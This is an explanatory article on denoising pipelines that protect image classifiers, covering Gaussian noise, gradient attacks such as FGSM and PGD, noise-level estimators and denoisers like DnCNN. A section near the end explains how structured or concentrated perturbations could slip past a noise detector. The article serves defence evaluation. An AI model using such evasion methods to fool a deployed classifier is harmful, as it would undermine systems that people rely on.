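# Detecting and removing Gaussian noise with a convolutional network before classification

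## What the defence is and what it faces

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "teapot" or "airplane". Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks, which are neural networks that slide small grids of learned weights across an image to pick out edges, textures and larger shapes. They do well on ordinary photographs but can fail when the pixel values change a little. The change may be random, like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light, or an attacker may have computed it to make the classifier give a wrong answer. A change of the second kind is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered image is called an adversarial example.

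One family of defences leaves the classifier as it is and cleans the picture first. The version that uses a separate network against Gaussian noise, a standard mathematical model of random noise, has this layout:

```
input image → noise detector → denoiser → target classifier → label
```

The noise detector classifies the image as clean or noisy, or estimates how noisy it is. An image that passes as clean can go straight to the target classifier, which the pipeline protects, because filtering tends to blur fine detail as it removes noise. Any other image goes to the denoiser, a convolutional network that returns an estimate of the clean image with the same number of pixels. The target classifier then labels that estimate as it would any photograph. Some designs leave out the detector and filter every input.

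The defence is attractive mainly because a defender can put a denoiser in front of a classifier without retraining the classifier, even when it is a commercial service whose internals outsiders can't see. But the denoiser and classifier together form a single function from pixels to labels, and an attacker can still search for inputs on which that function fails.

### Gaussian noise and the size of a perturbation

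A colour image holds three values for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Most file formats store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and machine-learning code often divides by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. Gaussian noise adds a separate random number z to every value:

noisy value = clean value + z, with z ~ N(0, σ²)

N(0, σ²) denotes a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, which is the noise level. About two thirds of the random numbers lie within σ of zero and about 95% within 2σ. Each is independent of its neighbours. Software usually clips pixel values that fall outside the permitted range, so the noise in very dark or very bright areas is not quite Gaussian.

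The value of σ for a given amount of noise depends on the pixel scale. On the 0–255 scale, σ = 25 is moderate grain, equal to 25/255, or about 0.098, on the 0–1 scale. A level of σ = 0.25 on the 0–1 scale is about 64 on the 0–255 scale, or roughly two and a half times as strong as σ = 25.

Attack research measures a perturbation as a whole. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, list the usual measures, of which two matter most for this defence. Write δ for the perturbation and δ₁ to δₙ for the changes to the n individual values:

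L2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

L∞ norm: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length. An L∞ limit of ε allows all values to change at once, each by at most ε.

Gaussian noise can be much larger than an adversarial perturbation. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has n = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 has an L2 length, before clipping, of about σ√n = 0.25 × 388 = 97. That is almost 200 times the length of the adversarial perturbations researchers often study, which have an L2 length of 0.5. Spread evenly, such a perturbation would change each value by about 0.0013, a third of one step on the 0–255 scale.

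The ratio of noise to adversarial perturbation is less extreme when the attack is limited in L∞. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, allowed their attacks to change each value by at most 4/255. On an image of 224 × 224 pixels, that permits an L2 length of up to 6.1, still only a sixteenth of the noise. Gaussian noise has no L∞ limit. Among 150,528 random draws, several will almost certainly lie more than 4σ from zero, and at σ = 0.25, 4σ is the entire range from black to white. *HyperNetworks with statistical filtering for defending adversarial examples* (2017) truncated its Gaussian noise at ±ε to make it comparable with adversarial perturbations.

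### Random noise as an attack

Noise can come from sensors and transmission, but an attacker can also add it deliberately when they don't know enough to compute a more effective attack. In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) tried this on a commercial service that labels images, finds faces and reads text. They had no knowledge of its algorithm, training data or full set of labels.

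Their figures are for impulse noise, which turns a chosen share of the pixel values fully dark or fully bright. They began at 5% and added 5 percentage points at a time until the service returned completely different labels. Over 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, this took 14.25% noise on average, and 35% was always enough. On 40 face photographs, the service stopped finding the face at 23.8% on average. People could still recognise the contents of the noisy images. For Gaussian noise, the researchers report only that results were similar and that enough variance always changed the output. They give no σ, so the percentages don't show precisely how much Gaussian noise is needed.

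In the same study, Hosseini and colleagues filtered the noisy images before sending them to the service. They used a weighted average of neighbouring pixels for impulse noise and a low-pass filter, which suppresses rapid changes from pixel to pixel, for Gaussian noise. In one example, the service labelled a picture of an antelope "mammal" with 92% confidence. With 10% impulse noise the top label became "ecosystem", and after filtering it was "mammal" again, at 92%. Across the ImageNet and face images, the outputs after filtering mostly matched those for the originals.

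This supports cleaning images before classification, though fairly loosely. The result is reported only as "mostly", with no recovery rate. The researchers also knew which noise they had added and chose the filter to suit it, whereas in practice a noise detector would have to identify the noise first. Nobody designed the noise to survive filtering. Two years later, *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) described the service as more robust than before but still easy to fool. It tested rotated images, and correcting them before they reached the service again restored most of the labels.

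Random trials cannot replace deliberate attacks in testing a defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A tester who tries a million of them has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, but an attacker searches for one deliberately.

### Perturbations computed from the gradient

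Training a classifier uses a loss L(x, y), which is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability for image x. The training program computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient ∇ₓL, which lists the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

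x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so each value moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The result uses the whole L∞ allowance and does more harm than random noise of equal size, because the small changes add up instead of largely cancelling. On MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, ε = 0.25 (with pixels from 0 to 1) gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a stronger network one of 89.4%. For one ImageNet photograph, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record changed the label given by GoogLeNet, a large convolutional network of the time.

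Projected gradient descent repeats the step with a smaller stride. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the stride, and Π is the projection that brings the image back inside the size limit after each step. For an L∞ limit, the projection clips every value to within ε of its original. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the limit. It recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can follow curves in the loss that a single step would overshoot. Despite the word "descent" in its name, the attack increases the loss.

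Mądry and colleagues also tested whether the attack's starting point matters. For each of several test images, they ran the attack from 100,000 random starts. The runs ended at many different perturbed images, but the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This evidence is experimental and not a proof, but it helps explain why *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls the method the standard benchmark attack.

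Both formulas work for an attacker who will accept any wrong label. To force a particular label, the attacker replaces y with that label and takes steps that decrease the loss instead of increasing it.

### How much the attacker knows

The formulas don't specify whether the attacker computes the gradient of the classifier alone or of the denoiser and classifier together. A defence that looks excellent against one of these attacks can look worthless against the other.

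| Attacker | Knowledge of the classifier | Knowledge of the denoiser | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds random noise | None needed | None | Raises the noise level until the label changes |
| Oblivious | Often complete | Unaware that it exists | Computes a perturbation against the bare classifier |
| Black-box | Answers to queries, or a similar model | May know that it exists | Estimates a useful direction, or transfers an attack from the similar model |
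| Adaptive white-box | Complete | Complete | Designs the attack against the whole pipeline |

Black-box attackers can fool a classifier without seeing its internals. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Some use only the classifier's final label. Other attackers train a substitute model and attack that instead of querying the classifier, because an adversarial example for one network often works on another.

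*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that researchers used "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" to mean different things. This confusion matters particularly for denoisers. Athalye and Carlini quote a denoiser paper by Liao and colleagues that claimed white-box security but conceded that its attacks were oblivious, meaning that the attacker had full access to the classifier but did not know about the denoiser. Under the stricter current usage, as in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), white-box access includes the defence mechanism as well as the classifier's parameters and gradients.

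Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to an oblivious attacker as a bare minimum that does not show whether a defence will withstand later attacks. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as fresh random numbers for each input, but should assume that attackers will learn the method.

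A fair objection is that real attackers seldom behave like this. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar point about network intrusion detection, which does not involve images, stating that there is no concrete evidence that any real intruder has used gradients to escape detection.

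The evaluation this defence needs depends on what the defender wants to claim. Accuracy on noisy photographs is enough if the only concern is sensor grain. A security claim also requires robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under an attack whose type and size are stated, and that attack must be adaptive. Even then, the figure is only an upper bound, because a stronger attack may be found.

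### From denoising autoencoders to learned filters

Researchers have put denoisers in front of classifiers for nearly as long as they have studied adversarial examples in deep networks. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tested this approach on MNIST with autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then rebuild it. A denoising autoencoder learns to rebuild a clean image from a corrupted one. They trained theirs on digits with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 (pixels from 0 to 1) and no adversarial examples.

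It worked well against attacks designed to fool the classifiers alone. Four classifiers that had misclassified nearly all the adversarial digits misclassified between 4.9% and 11.5% of them with the defence in place. Training with stronger noise, σ = 0.5, raised the error to between 10.0% and 16.3%. Autoencoders trained on actual adversarial examples brought it down to between 2.2% and 9.2%, so Gaussian noise was a passable substitute for adversarial examples in training.

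Gu and Rigazio then attacked the autoencoder and classifier as a single network. New adversarial examples were easy to find, and they needed smaller changes than those against the classifier alone. With an autoencoder trained on adversarial examples in front of the convolutional classifier, the average distortion needed fell from 0.095 to 0.038. The Gaussian-trained autoencoder had the same weakness. They suggested that an autoencoder trained without reference to the classification task has blind spots of its own, which an attacker can exploit along with the classifier's. The pipeline's basic difficulty was thus known from the start, although the evidence came only from small images of digits, and Carlini and Wagner later warned against judging defences on MNIST alone.

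From 2017 on, researchers returned to the idea with larger networks and colour photographs. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes PixelDefend as using a convolutional network to move a perturbed image back towards the region of pixel space that natural images occupy, before the unchanged classifier processes it. Liao and colleagues' denoiser took first place in a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences.

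Some filtering defences also add noise. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to every input and then applies several rounds of bilateral filtering, which averages nearby pixels of similar colour. The reasoning is that a filter removes most perturbations but misses some that lie close to natural images. These tend to be isolated points, so random noise is likely to disrupt them.

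## Telling whether an image is noisy, and how noisy

### Why detect before filtering

A denoiser can only harm a clean image, and it can make a slightly noisy one worse. Ghanbaralizadeh Bahnemiri, Ponomarenko and Egiazarian (2021), in *Learning-based Noise Component Map Estimation for Image Denoising*, tested several denoisers on 72 noisy images and scored the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures in decibels (dB) how closely an image matches the clean original (higher is better). With an average σ of 5 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 255), the unfiltered images scored 34.2 dB. DnCNN and CBDNet, two convolutional denoisers that receive no estimate of σ, lowered the score, one to 34.1 dB and the other to 31.7 dB. With an average σ of 10, both raised the score from 28.3 dB to at least 31.0 dB.

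When a noise detector holds back noisy images, the target classifier's gain depends on how often the detector is wrong and how many incoming images are clean.

Many denoisers also need σ as an input. FFDNet, for example, takes a map of noise levels along with the picture. In *Beyond Fixed Inference*, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a pipeline that estimates σ from pixel differences within 2 × 2 blocks, then uses the estimate to set a multi-step denoiser's starting point and number of steps. They argue that a denoiser set for more noise than is present smooths away fine structure. Setting it for too little noise is often worse and can produce severe artefacts.

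The estimate has to be fairly accurate. Ponomarenko, Gapon and colleagues (2017) put the tolerance at 20% of the variance σ², or about 10% of σ, in *Blind estimation of white Gaussian noise variance in highly textured images*. Ghanbaralizadeh Bahnemiri and colleagues also use a limit of 10% for σ.

Some pipelines don't need an estimate of the noise level. A "blind" denoiser such as DnCNN trains on images with many noise levels and has to infer the level from the image. Shen (2026), in *A statistical theory for blind denoising*, cites recent image generators that use blind denoisers and perform as well as or better than those given σ. In the 2021 comparison, supplying an estimate helped mainly when the noise was weak. At an average σ of 5, the best denoiser with estimated noise levels scored 37.5 dB and the best blind one 37.0 dB, but at an average of 30, both scored 27.8 dB.

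### Estimating σ from fine detail

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, but the noise in each is independent. Differences between neighbours therefore contain little of the picture and much of the noise. The classical estimate of σ measures these differences with a wavelet transform, which splits an image into coefficients that record change at different scales. *Hyperparameter selection for Discrete Mumford-Shah* (2021) calls it the most usual method. With the simplest wavelet, the Haar wavelet, it works like this:

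1. Divide the image into 2 × 2 blocks, with values a and b in the top row and c and d below.
2. For each block, compute the diagonal coefficient w = (a − b − c + d) / 2. Where the picture is flat or changes at a steady rate, its contribution cancels. The four noise values remain, and their combination has a standard deviation of √(4σ²) / 2 = σ.
3. Find the median of |w| over all blocks.
4. Divide it by 0.6745.

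σ̂ = median(|w|) / 0.6745

*Rule of Three for Superresolution of Still Images* (2014) explains that dividing the median by 0.6745 converts it to a standard deviation, because half of all draws from a normal distribution lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of zero. A median of 16.9 gives an estimate of about 25. Edges produce some very large coefficients, but these barely change the median if they are few. The version in *Hyperparameter selection for Discrete Mumford-Shah* also includes horizontal and vertical coefficients. Its denoising results were similar with the estimated and the true σ.

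The method overestimates the noise when fine texture, such as grass or cloth, fills much of the image. Suppose the texture alone produces roughly normal coefficients with standard deviation τ. Variances of independent quantities add, so the estimate is about √(σ² + τ²). With τ = 5, noise of σ = 25 gives an estimate of 25.5, which is close enough. Noise of σ = 5 gives 7.1, and a clean image gives 5.

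*Noise-Level Estimation from Single Color Image Using Correlations Between Textures* (2019) calls the problem ill-posed, because no method can completely separate texture from noise in a single image. Its method uses the fact that texture tends to vary together in the red, green and blue channels, while the noise in them is unrelated. The problem is much easier with two frames of a still scene, because subtracting one from the other cancels the picture and leaves only noise. However, a classifier usually receives a single image.

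Ponomarenko and colleagues measured how often more elaborate estimators fail. They collected 300 nearly noise-free photographs, many of them highly textured, and added Gaussian noise. At σ = 5, three existing methods missed the true variance by more than 20% on 49, 88 and 97 of the images, while their own method did so on 23. Their method splits the image into overlapping 8 × 8 blocks, keeps the 49 of 64 frequency components with the least energy, and repeatedly discards blocks that vary too much to be plain noise. Randomly chosen photographs would give lower failure rates, but the researchers say that on images without flat regions even the best existing methods overestimate the variance, often several times over.

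On more typical images, standard estimators have errors of a few percent, according to *Reconstruction-Aware Distribution Matching for Inverse Problems with Unpaired Data* (2026). In *Image Denoising Using Lower Semi-Frames*, Hemalatha and Johnson (2026) replace the median with an average over the lowest 20–35% of coefficient energies, where image structure interferes least, and correct for omitting the rest. Their mean error fell from 5.55% at σ = 15 to 1.73% at σ = 30, though they tested only three images.

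Shen's theory gives a limit on what any estimator can achieve, even one with complete knowledge of how clean images are distributed. Let d be the number of values in the image and k the complexity of the set of possible clean images, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the smallest achievable mean squared error is:

1/d + k²/d²

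The first term comes from the randomness of the noise and shrinks as the image grows. The second arises because variation in the picture can be mistaken for a change in the noise level. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, d is 150,528, and the second term is the larger one once k exceeds √d, or about 388. The typical error is on the order of 0.3% when k is below that threshold. Above it, a larger image reduces the error only if its complexity grows more slowly than its number of pixels.

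### Sorting images into noise levels

A convolutional network can learn from examples to tell grain from texture. In *Detection of Gaussian noise and its level using deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Chuah, Khaw and colleagues (2017) trained one to detect whether an image is noisy, and how noisy, before any denoising. They trained it on 12,000 images and tested it on 3,000, with noise added at different levels. The network sorts images into ten classes: one for clean images and nine for noise levels from σ = 10 to σ = 90 in steps of 10. It chose the right class 74.7% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing if the classes were equally common.

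That leaves about 760 of the 3,000 test images in the wrong class, and the consequences depend on which class. Mistaking σ = 60 for 50 is an error of 17%, not far outside the tolerance for denoising. Mistaking 10 for 20 gives an estimate twice the true value, and confusing 10 with clean changes whether the image is denoised. Overall accuracy weights all these errors equally, so it can't show how well the network would work for choosing which images to denoise.

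Errors probably fall mostly between adjacent noise levels, since those images look most alike. A later network sorted electron-microscope images into four classes, from clean to a noise variance of 0.03 (with pixel values from 0 to 1). It misclassified 15 of 240 test images, always into an adjacent class. It put seven of the 60 clean images in the lowest noise class but classified no noisy image as clean. A pipeline using that network would have filtered those seven images needlessly but missed no noisy ones. This is only indirect evidence about the 2017 network, because microscope images differ from ordinary photographs.

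The method can do better than 74.7%. *dnn noise estimation*, a public code repository, reports 97.7% on ten noise levels for the same network design with altered training settings. A much smaller network, with 1,787 parameters instead of 447,080, reached 98.3%. Both worked on 32 × 32 pixel patches from only a handful of photographs, so the test covered less variety than the accuracy might suggest. A third network, which reused fixed features from an object-recognition model, reached only 43.1%. The repository's author attributes this to too little data and overfitting. Another possible reason is that features useful for recognising objects tend to discard grain.

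### Estimating σ patch by patch

Noise classes ten units apart are too coarse for a denoiser that needs σ to within 10%, at least when the noise is weak. A network can instead estimate σ as a continuous value. NoiseNet, a convolutional network from 2018, does this for patches of 32 × 32 pixels. One output branch predicts σ for the patch, and a second predicts the standard deviation of the first branch's error, so that a more reliable estimate from a patch of clear sky can be given more weight than one from a patch of gravel.

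If patch i has estimate sᵢ and uncertainty uᵢ, a standard way to combine the patches is to weight each by the inverse of its squared uncertainty:

σ̂ = Σ(sᵢ / uᵢ²) / Σ(1 / uᵢ²)

A patch with twice the uncertainty then gets a quarter of the weight. NoiseNet's procedure is more complex because its designers wanted to measure camera noise that changes with brightness. It repeatedly fits a noise model to many local estimates while limiting the influence of outliers. On real photographs, it was more accurate than the established methods its designers compared it with.

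Ghanbaralizadeh Bahnemiri and colleagues built SDNet, a network that estimates σ for every pixel. They trained it on patches from 4,238 nearly noise-free images and deliberately included many with weak noise, which is the hardest to measure. For uniform Gaussian noise, they used the median of the per-pixel estimates as the estimate for the whole image. The table gives the relative errors on 24 images for SDNet, the 2017 method of Ponomarenko and colleagues, and VDNet, an earlier network that estimates and removes noise together.

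| True σ (pixels from 0 to 255) | SDNet | Ponomarenko and colleagues | VDNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.0% | 40.7% | 178.3% |
| 5 | 10.6% | 20.4% | 90.6% |
| 10 | 4.3% | 5.4% | 32.5% |
| 30 | 1.8% | 1.4% | 6.3% |

Learning helps most when the noise is weak, though even then SDNet misses the 10% target. At σ = 30, the older method, which involves no training, is slightly better. Clipping causes a different problem when the noise is strong. At σ = 75 with clipping, SDNet's error was 1.0%, while four other methods had errors of 15% to 21%. Half of SDNet's training patches had clipped noise, which probably explains its lower error.

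### Identifying the kind of noise

All these estimates assume Gaussian noise. Camera sensors also produce Poisson noise, which comes from random variation in the number of photons they count and depends on brightness. Fantasia, Calatroni and colleagues (2025), in *Patch-based learning of adaptive Total Variation parameter maps for blind image denoising*, trained a network to label patches of 64 × 64 pixels as having Gaussian or Poisson noise. The label determines which of two denoising models the pipeline uses.

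They tested it on patches from 50 images at several noise strengths. For Gaussian noise, with pixels from 0 to 1, the share of patches it labelled correctly rose steeply with the variance:

| Variance σ² | σ on the 0–255 scale | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.015 | 31.2 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 36.1 | 0.99 |
| 0.03 | 44.2 | 1.0 |

Accuracy on Poisson noise was 0.98 or 0.99 at every strength tested, but at a variance of 0.01 the network misclassified a third of the Gaussian patches as Poisson, even though its training data included that level and the grain is plainly visible. A majority vote over all the patches in an image could correct many of these mistakes, but not if they cluster in particular images. The network also has no class for clean images, so its output can be used to choose between denoisers but not to tell whether an image needs one.

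A design from 2020 builds detection into the denoiser. Its developers first train a classifier to separate noisy images from clean ones. The classifier's internal layers turn an image into features, which are numbers that describe its local patterns. A second network learns to remove the noise from those features, and a decoder converts the cleaned features back into pixels. The developers reasoned that features which distinguish noisy from clean images should also help remove the noise. One trained model covers low noise levels and another covers high ones. On 68 greyscale test images, the design improved the peak signal-to-noise ratio by an average of 0.99 dB over the denoisers in the comparison. The ratio measures picture quality but not the classifier's accuracy.

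### Perturbations that escape the detector

The tests of these detectors used random noise. The detectors can miss an adversarial perturbation because it is too small. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5 (pixels from 0 to 1), spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, changes each value by only about 0.33 on the 0–255 scale. If the image already has noise of σ = 3, the combined level is √(3² + 0.33²) = 3.02. That is an increase of less than 1%, whereas SDNet's error at that level is 20%.

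An attack with an L∞ limit of 4/255 is easier to notice, because it can raise the noise estimate for a flat, clean image to about 4 if its changes vary from pixel to pixel as noise does. But mild texture has the same effect, so a threshold low enough to catch the attack would also send many clean photographs to the denoiser.

An attacker can hide much larger changes by giving them structure. If all four values in each 2 × 2 block shift by the same amount, the shifts cancel in a − b − c + d, so the Haar estimate of σ stays the same however large they are. An attacker can also concentrate the changes in one area, because the median limits their influence. Altering 10% of the blocks in a noisy, untextured image can raise the estimate by at most about 13%, whatever the new values are. A trained network doesn't follow this formula and might respond to some of these patterns, but good results on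 independent Gaussian noise are no evidence that it will.

A missed perturbation can be worse than having no detector, because the image passes as clean and reaches the target classifier unfiltered. If the detector only supplies σ, a low estimate makes the denoiser filter lightly, which may leave the attack largely intact. Filtering every input avoids this problem but loses some fine detail. Detectors built for adversarial inputs use other evidence, such as a change in the prediction after denoising.

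## How a convolutional network removes Gaussian noise

Training data for a denoiser is easy to make. A program adds randomly generated Gaussian noise v to a clean photograph x, producing a noisy input y = x + v for which the correct output is already known. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond a Gaussian Denoiser*, used such pairs to train DnCNN, which is still commonly compared with newer denoisers. They cut 204,800 patches of 40 × 40 pixels from 400 greyscale photographs, and training took about six hours on one graphics card.

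### The layers of DnCNN

The version for a single known noise level has 17 layers:

1. The first layer applies 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels to the noisy image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid the size of the image that records how strongly one small pattern is present at each position. The layer then sets negative values to zero.
2. Each of the next 15 layers applies 64 new filters to all 64 maps at once. Batch normalisation then rescales the results to a standard mean and spread, measured over a batch of training patches, and the layer again sets negative values to zero.
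3. The last layer combines the 64 maps into one image of the original size.

The filters contain about 554,000 weights. Each layer extends the network's reach by one pixel in every direction, so each output pixel depends on a window of 35 × 35 input pixels. Stronger noise requires a larger window because the network has to average over more pixels to cancel it. At σ = 25 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 255), the best previous methods used windows from 36 × 36 to 361 × 361. Zhang and colleagues chose a window close to the smallest of these to test whether a network could compete with so little context.

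### Predicting the noise instead of the picture

DnCNN's output is an estimate of the noise, R(y). Subtracting it gives the cleaned image:

x̂ = y − R(y)

This approach is called residual learning. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the squared error between the estimated noise and the noise that the program actually added:

loss = average of ½ ‖R(y) − (y − x)‖²

The noisy image already looks much like the clean one, so a network that outputs the clean image must mainly learn to copy its input through 17 layers of filters, which is awkward. DnCNN instead estimates the noise and subtracts it from the input, so its layers only have to separate out the noise. In tests at σ = 25, residual learning and batch normalisation together gave better results than either did alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two help each other because the values inside the network become more Gaussian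 and depend less on the content of the picture.

Later experiments make residual learning look more like a training aid than a different way of denoising. In *FFDNet*, a follow-up by three of the same researchers, Zhang, Zuo and Zhang (2017) found that it sped up training but made almost no difference to the final score. The algebra supports this. The error in the estimated noise is the error in the cleaned image with its sign reversed, so predicting the noise and predicting the clean image give the same squared error and have the same ideal solution. However, in *On the Relation between Color Image Denoising and Classification*, Wu, Timofte and colleagues (2017) found a clear advantage for predicting the noise, with a shallower network and colour photographs.

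A network can also remove the noise gradually. *Class-Aware Fully-Convolutional Gaussian and Poisson Denoising* (Remez, Litany and colleagues, 2018) describes a network with 20 layers, each of which adds a partial correction to the image. The error fell steadily from layer to layer, even though the training loss covered only the final sum. The shallow layers dealt with local noise, while the deeper ones restored edges and strengthened textures.

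### Scoring the result

The standard score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared difference between the output and the clean original, with pixel values from 0 to 255. Raising the PSNR by 10 dB cuts the MSE to a tenth, and raising it by 3 dB cuts the MSE to about half. An unfiltered image with noise of σ = 25 has an MSE of 625, so its PSNR is 20.2 dB.

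The table shows average scores on BSD68, a set of 68 greyscale photographs. BM3D is a hand-designed method that finds similar patches within an image and filters them together. ATD-U, from *ATD* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2026), is a transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image to each other directly.

| σ | Unfiltered | BM3D | DnCNN (2016) | ATD-U (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 24.61 dB | 31.07 dB | 31.73 dB | 32.02 dB |
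| 25 | 20.17 dB | 28.57 dB | 29.23 dB | 29.56 dB |
| 50 | 14.15 dB | 25.62 dB | 26.23 dB | 26.65 dB |

At σ = 25, DnCNN cuts the squared error to about an eighth, which reduces the typical error per pixel from 25 to about 9. Further gains have been difficult, with ten years of work reducing the remaining squared error by less than 10%. The DnCNN paper cites an estimate that no method could beat BM3D by more than about 0.7 dB at σ = 50. That estimate was too low, since ATD-U beats BM3D by 1.03 dB.

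The top entries in a recent competition also scored almost the same. In *The Third Challenge on Image Denoising at NTIRE 2026*, Paudel, Van Gool and colleagues (2026) report on a contest at σ = 50 with no limit on network size. The winner scored 29.90 dB, and the next three teams were within 0.03 dB. These scores aren't comparable with those for BSD68 because the test used high-resolution colour images. The second-placed team trained on more than 140,000 images. But for DnCNN, using more than 400 images brought negligible improvement, and Wu and colleagues got nearly as good a result from 1,000 images as from a million. Larger networks probably make better use of extra data.

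### The U-Net shape

DnCNN works at full resolution throughout, so covering a wide area of the image takes a lot of computation. It would need 50 layers to cover a window of 101 × 101 pixels. ATD-U and many other recent denoisers instead use the U-Net, a layout that Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) designed in *U-Net* for outlining cells in microscope images.

The first half of a U-Net shrinks the image in stages. At each stage, two layers of 3 × 3 filters process the feature maps, and a pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. Pooling halves the width and height of the maps, so a 3 × 3 filter at the next stage covers twice the distance in the original image. The network doubles the number of maps to compensate for their smaller size. The second half of the network enlarges the maps stage by stage until they are back at full size.

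Shrinking an image helps remove noise because averaging pixels reduces it. Averaging a 2 × 2 block reduces the noise from σ to σ/2, and averaging an 8 × 8 block reduces it to σ/8, or about 3 when σ = 25. A network can learn to do this averaging, and many denoisers replace the pooling step with learned filters. Large shapes are easy to recover from the 8 × 8 averages, but the exact positions of edges are lost.

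Skip connections bring back the lost fine detail by copying the feature maps from each stage of the first half of the network to the stage of the same size in the second half, where the network joins them to the enlarged maps. The copied maps contain both fine detail and noise, while the enlarged maps contain the wider context that helps the next filters distinguish a faint bright line that continues an edge from a chance alignment of noisy pixels. DnCNN's subtraction is also a skip connection, a single one from input to output.

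FFDNet widens the window with less computation. It splits the image into four half-size images, each made of every second pixel in both directions, and processes them together. With this split, its 15 layers cover a window of 62 × 62 pixels, and it runs nearly three times as fast as the same network without the split. The split raised the score by 0.09 dB at σ = 50 but lowered it by 0.02 dB at σ = 15, which fits the rule that strong noise needs a larger window.

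### The average of all plausible images

Training on squared error pushes a network of any shape towards outputting the average of the clean values a noisy pixel could have come from, weighted by their probability. Suppose a noisy pixel is equally likely to have come from a clean value of 100 or 140. Guessing 100 gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 1,600 the other half, or 800 on average. Guessing 120 always gives 400, the lowest possible average, even though the clean value is never 120.

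Milanfar and Delbracio (2024), in *Denoising*, give the general proof. Fix a noisy image y and let x̂ be the denoiser's output. The expected squared error is:

E[‖x̂ − x‖² | y] = ‖x̂‖² − 2 x̂ · E[x|y] + E[‖x‖² | y]

The derivative of the expected squared error given y with respect to x̂ is 2x̂ − 2E[x|y], which is zero when x̂ = E[x|y]. This is the conditional mean, the average of all clean images that could have produced y, each weighted by its probability given y.

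The average of many sharp images is usually blurred. Under heavy noise, many arrangements of grass blades could fit the same patch of lawn, and their average is a smooth green area that looks like none of them. Milanfar and Delbracio point out that an image can therefore have a high PSNR and still look poor.

Several methods produce sharper results, but each has drawbacks. Wu and colleagues added a penalty for errors in the differences between neighbouring pixels, which pushes the network to reproduce edges. Other denoisers pick one plausible clean image at random instead of averaging them all. The result looks sharp but contains invented detail, and its expected squared error is twice that of the average, or 3 dB higher. A denoiser can also be trained on a loss that involves the target classifier, which more directly measures how denoising affects classification.

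Remez and colleagues instead narrowed the range of plausible images by training separate denoisers for faces, pets, flowers, living rooms and streets, and used a classifier to choose which one to apply. The specialised denoisers did significantly better than the general one, and letting the classifier choose worked about as well as supplying the true category. Using this design in front of a target classifier is partly circular, however, because the pipeline has to classify the noisy image before it can clean it for classification.

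### Tweedie's formula

For Gaussian noise, the conditional mean has a remarkably simple form, known as Tweedie's formula:

E[x|y] = y + σ² ∇log p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability density of noisy images, taken over all clean images and all draws of the noise. The gradient ∇log p(y) points in the direction in which the density rises fastest relative to its current value. The best estimate of the clean image is the noisy image plus σ² times this gradient, which moves the image towards more probable noisy images.

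*Solving Imaging Inverse Problems Using Plug-and-Play Denoisers* (2025) gives a short derivation:

1. For a given clean image x, the density of y is a Gaussian centred on x. Its gradient with respect to y is −(y − x)/σ² times the density itself.
2. Averaging over all clean images gives ∇p(y) = p(y) · (E[x|y] − y)/σ².
3. Dividing by p(y) turns the left side into ∇log p(y), and rearranging gives the formula.

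*Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) traces the first published version of Tweedie's formula to Robbins in 1956. *Physics Matters in PnP* (2026) reports that Miyasawa discovered it independently.

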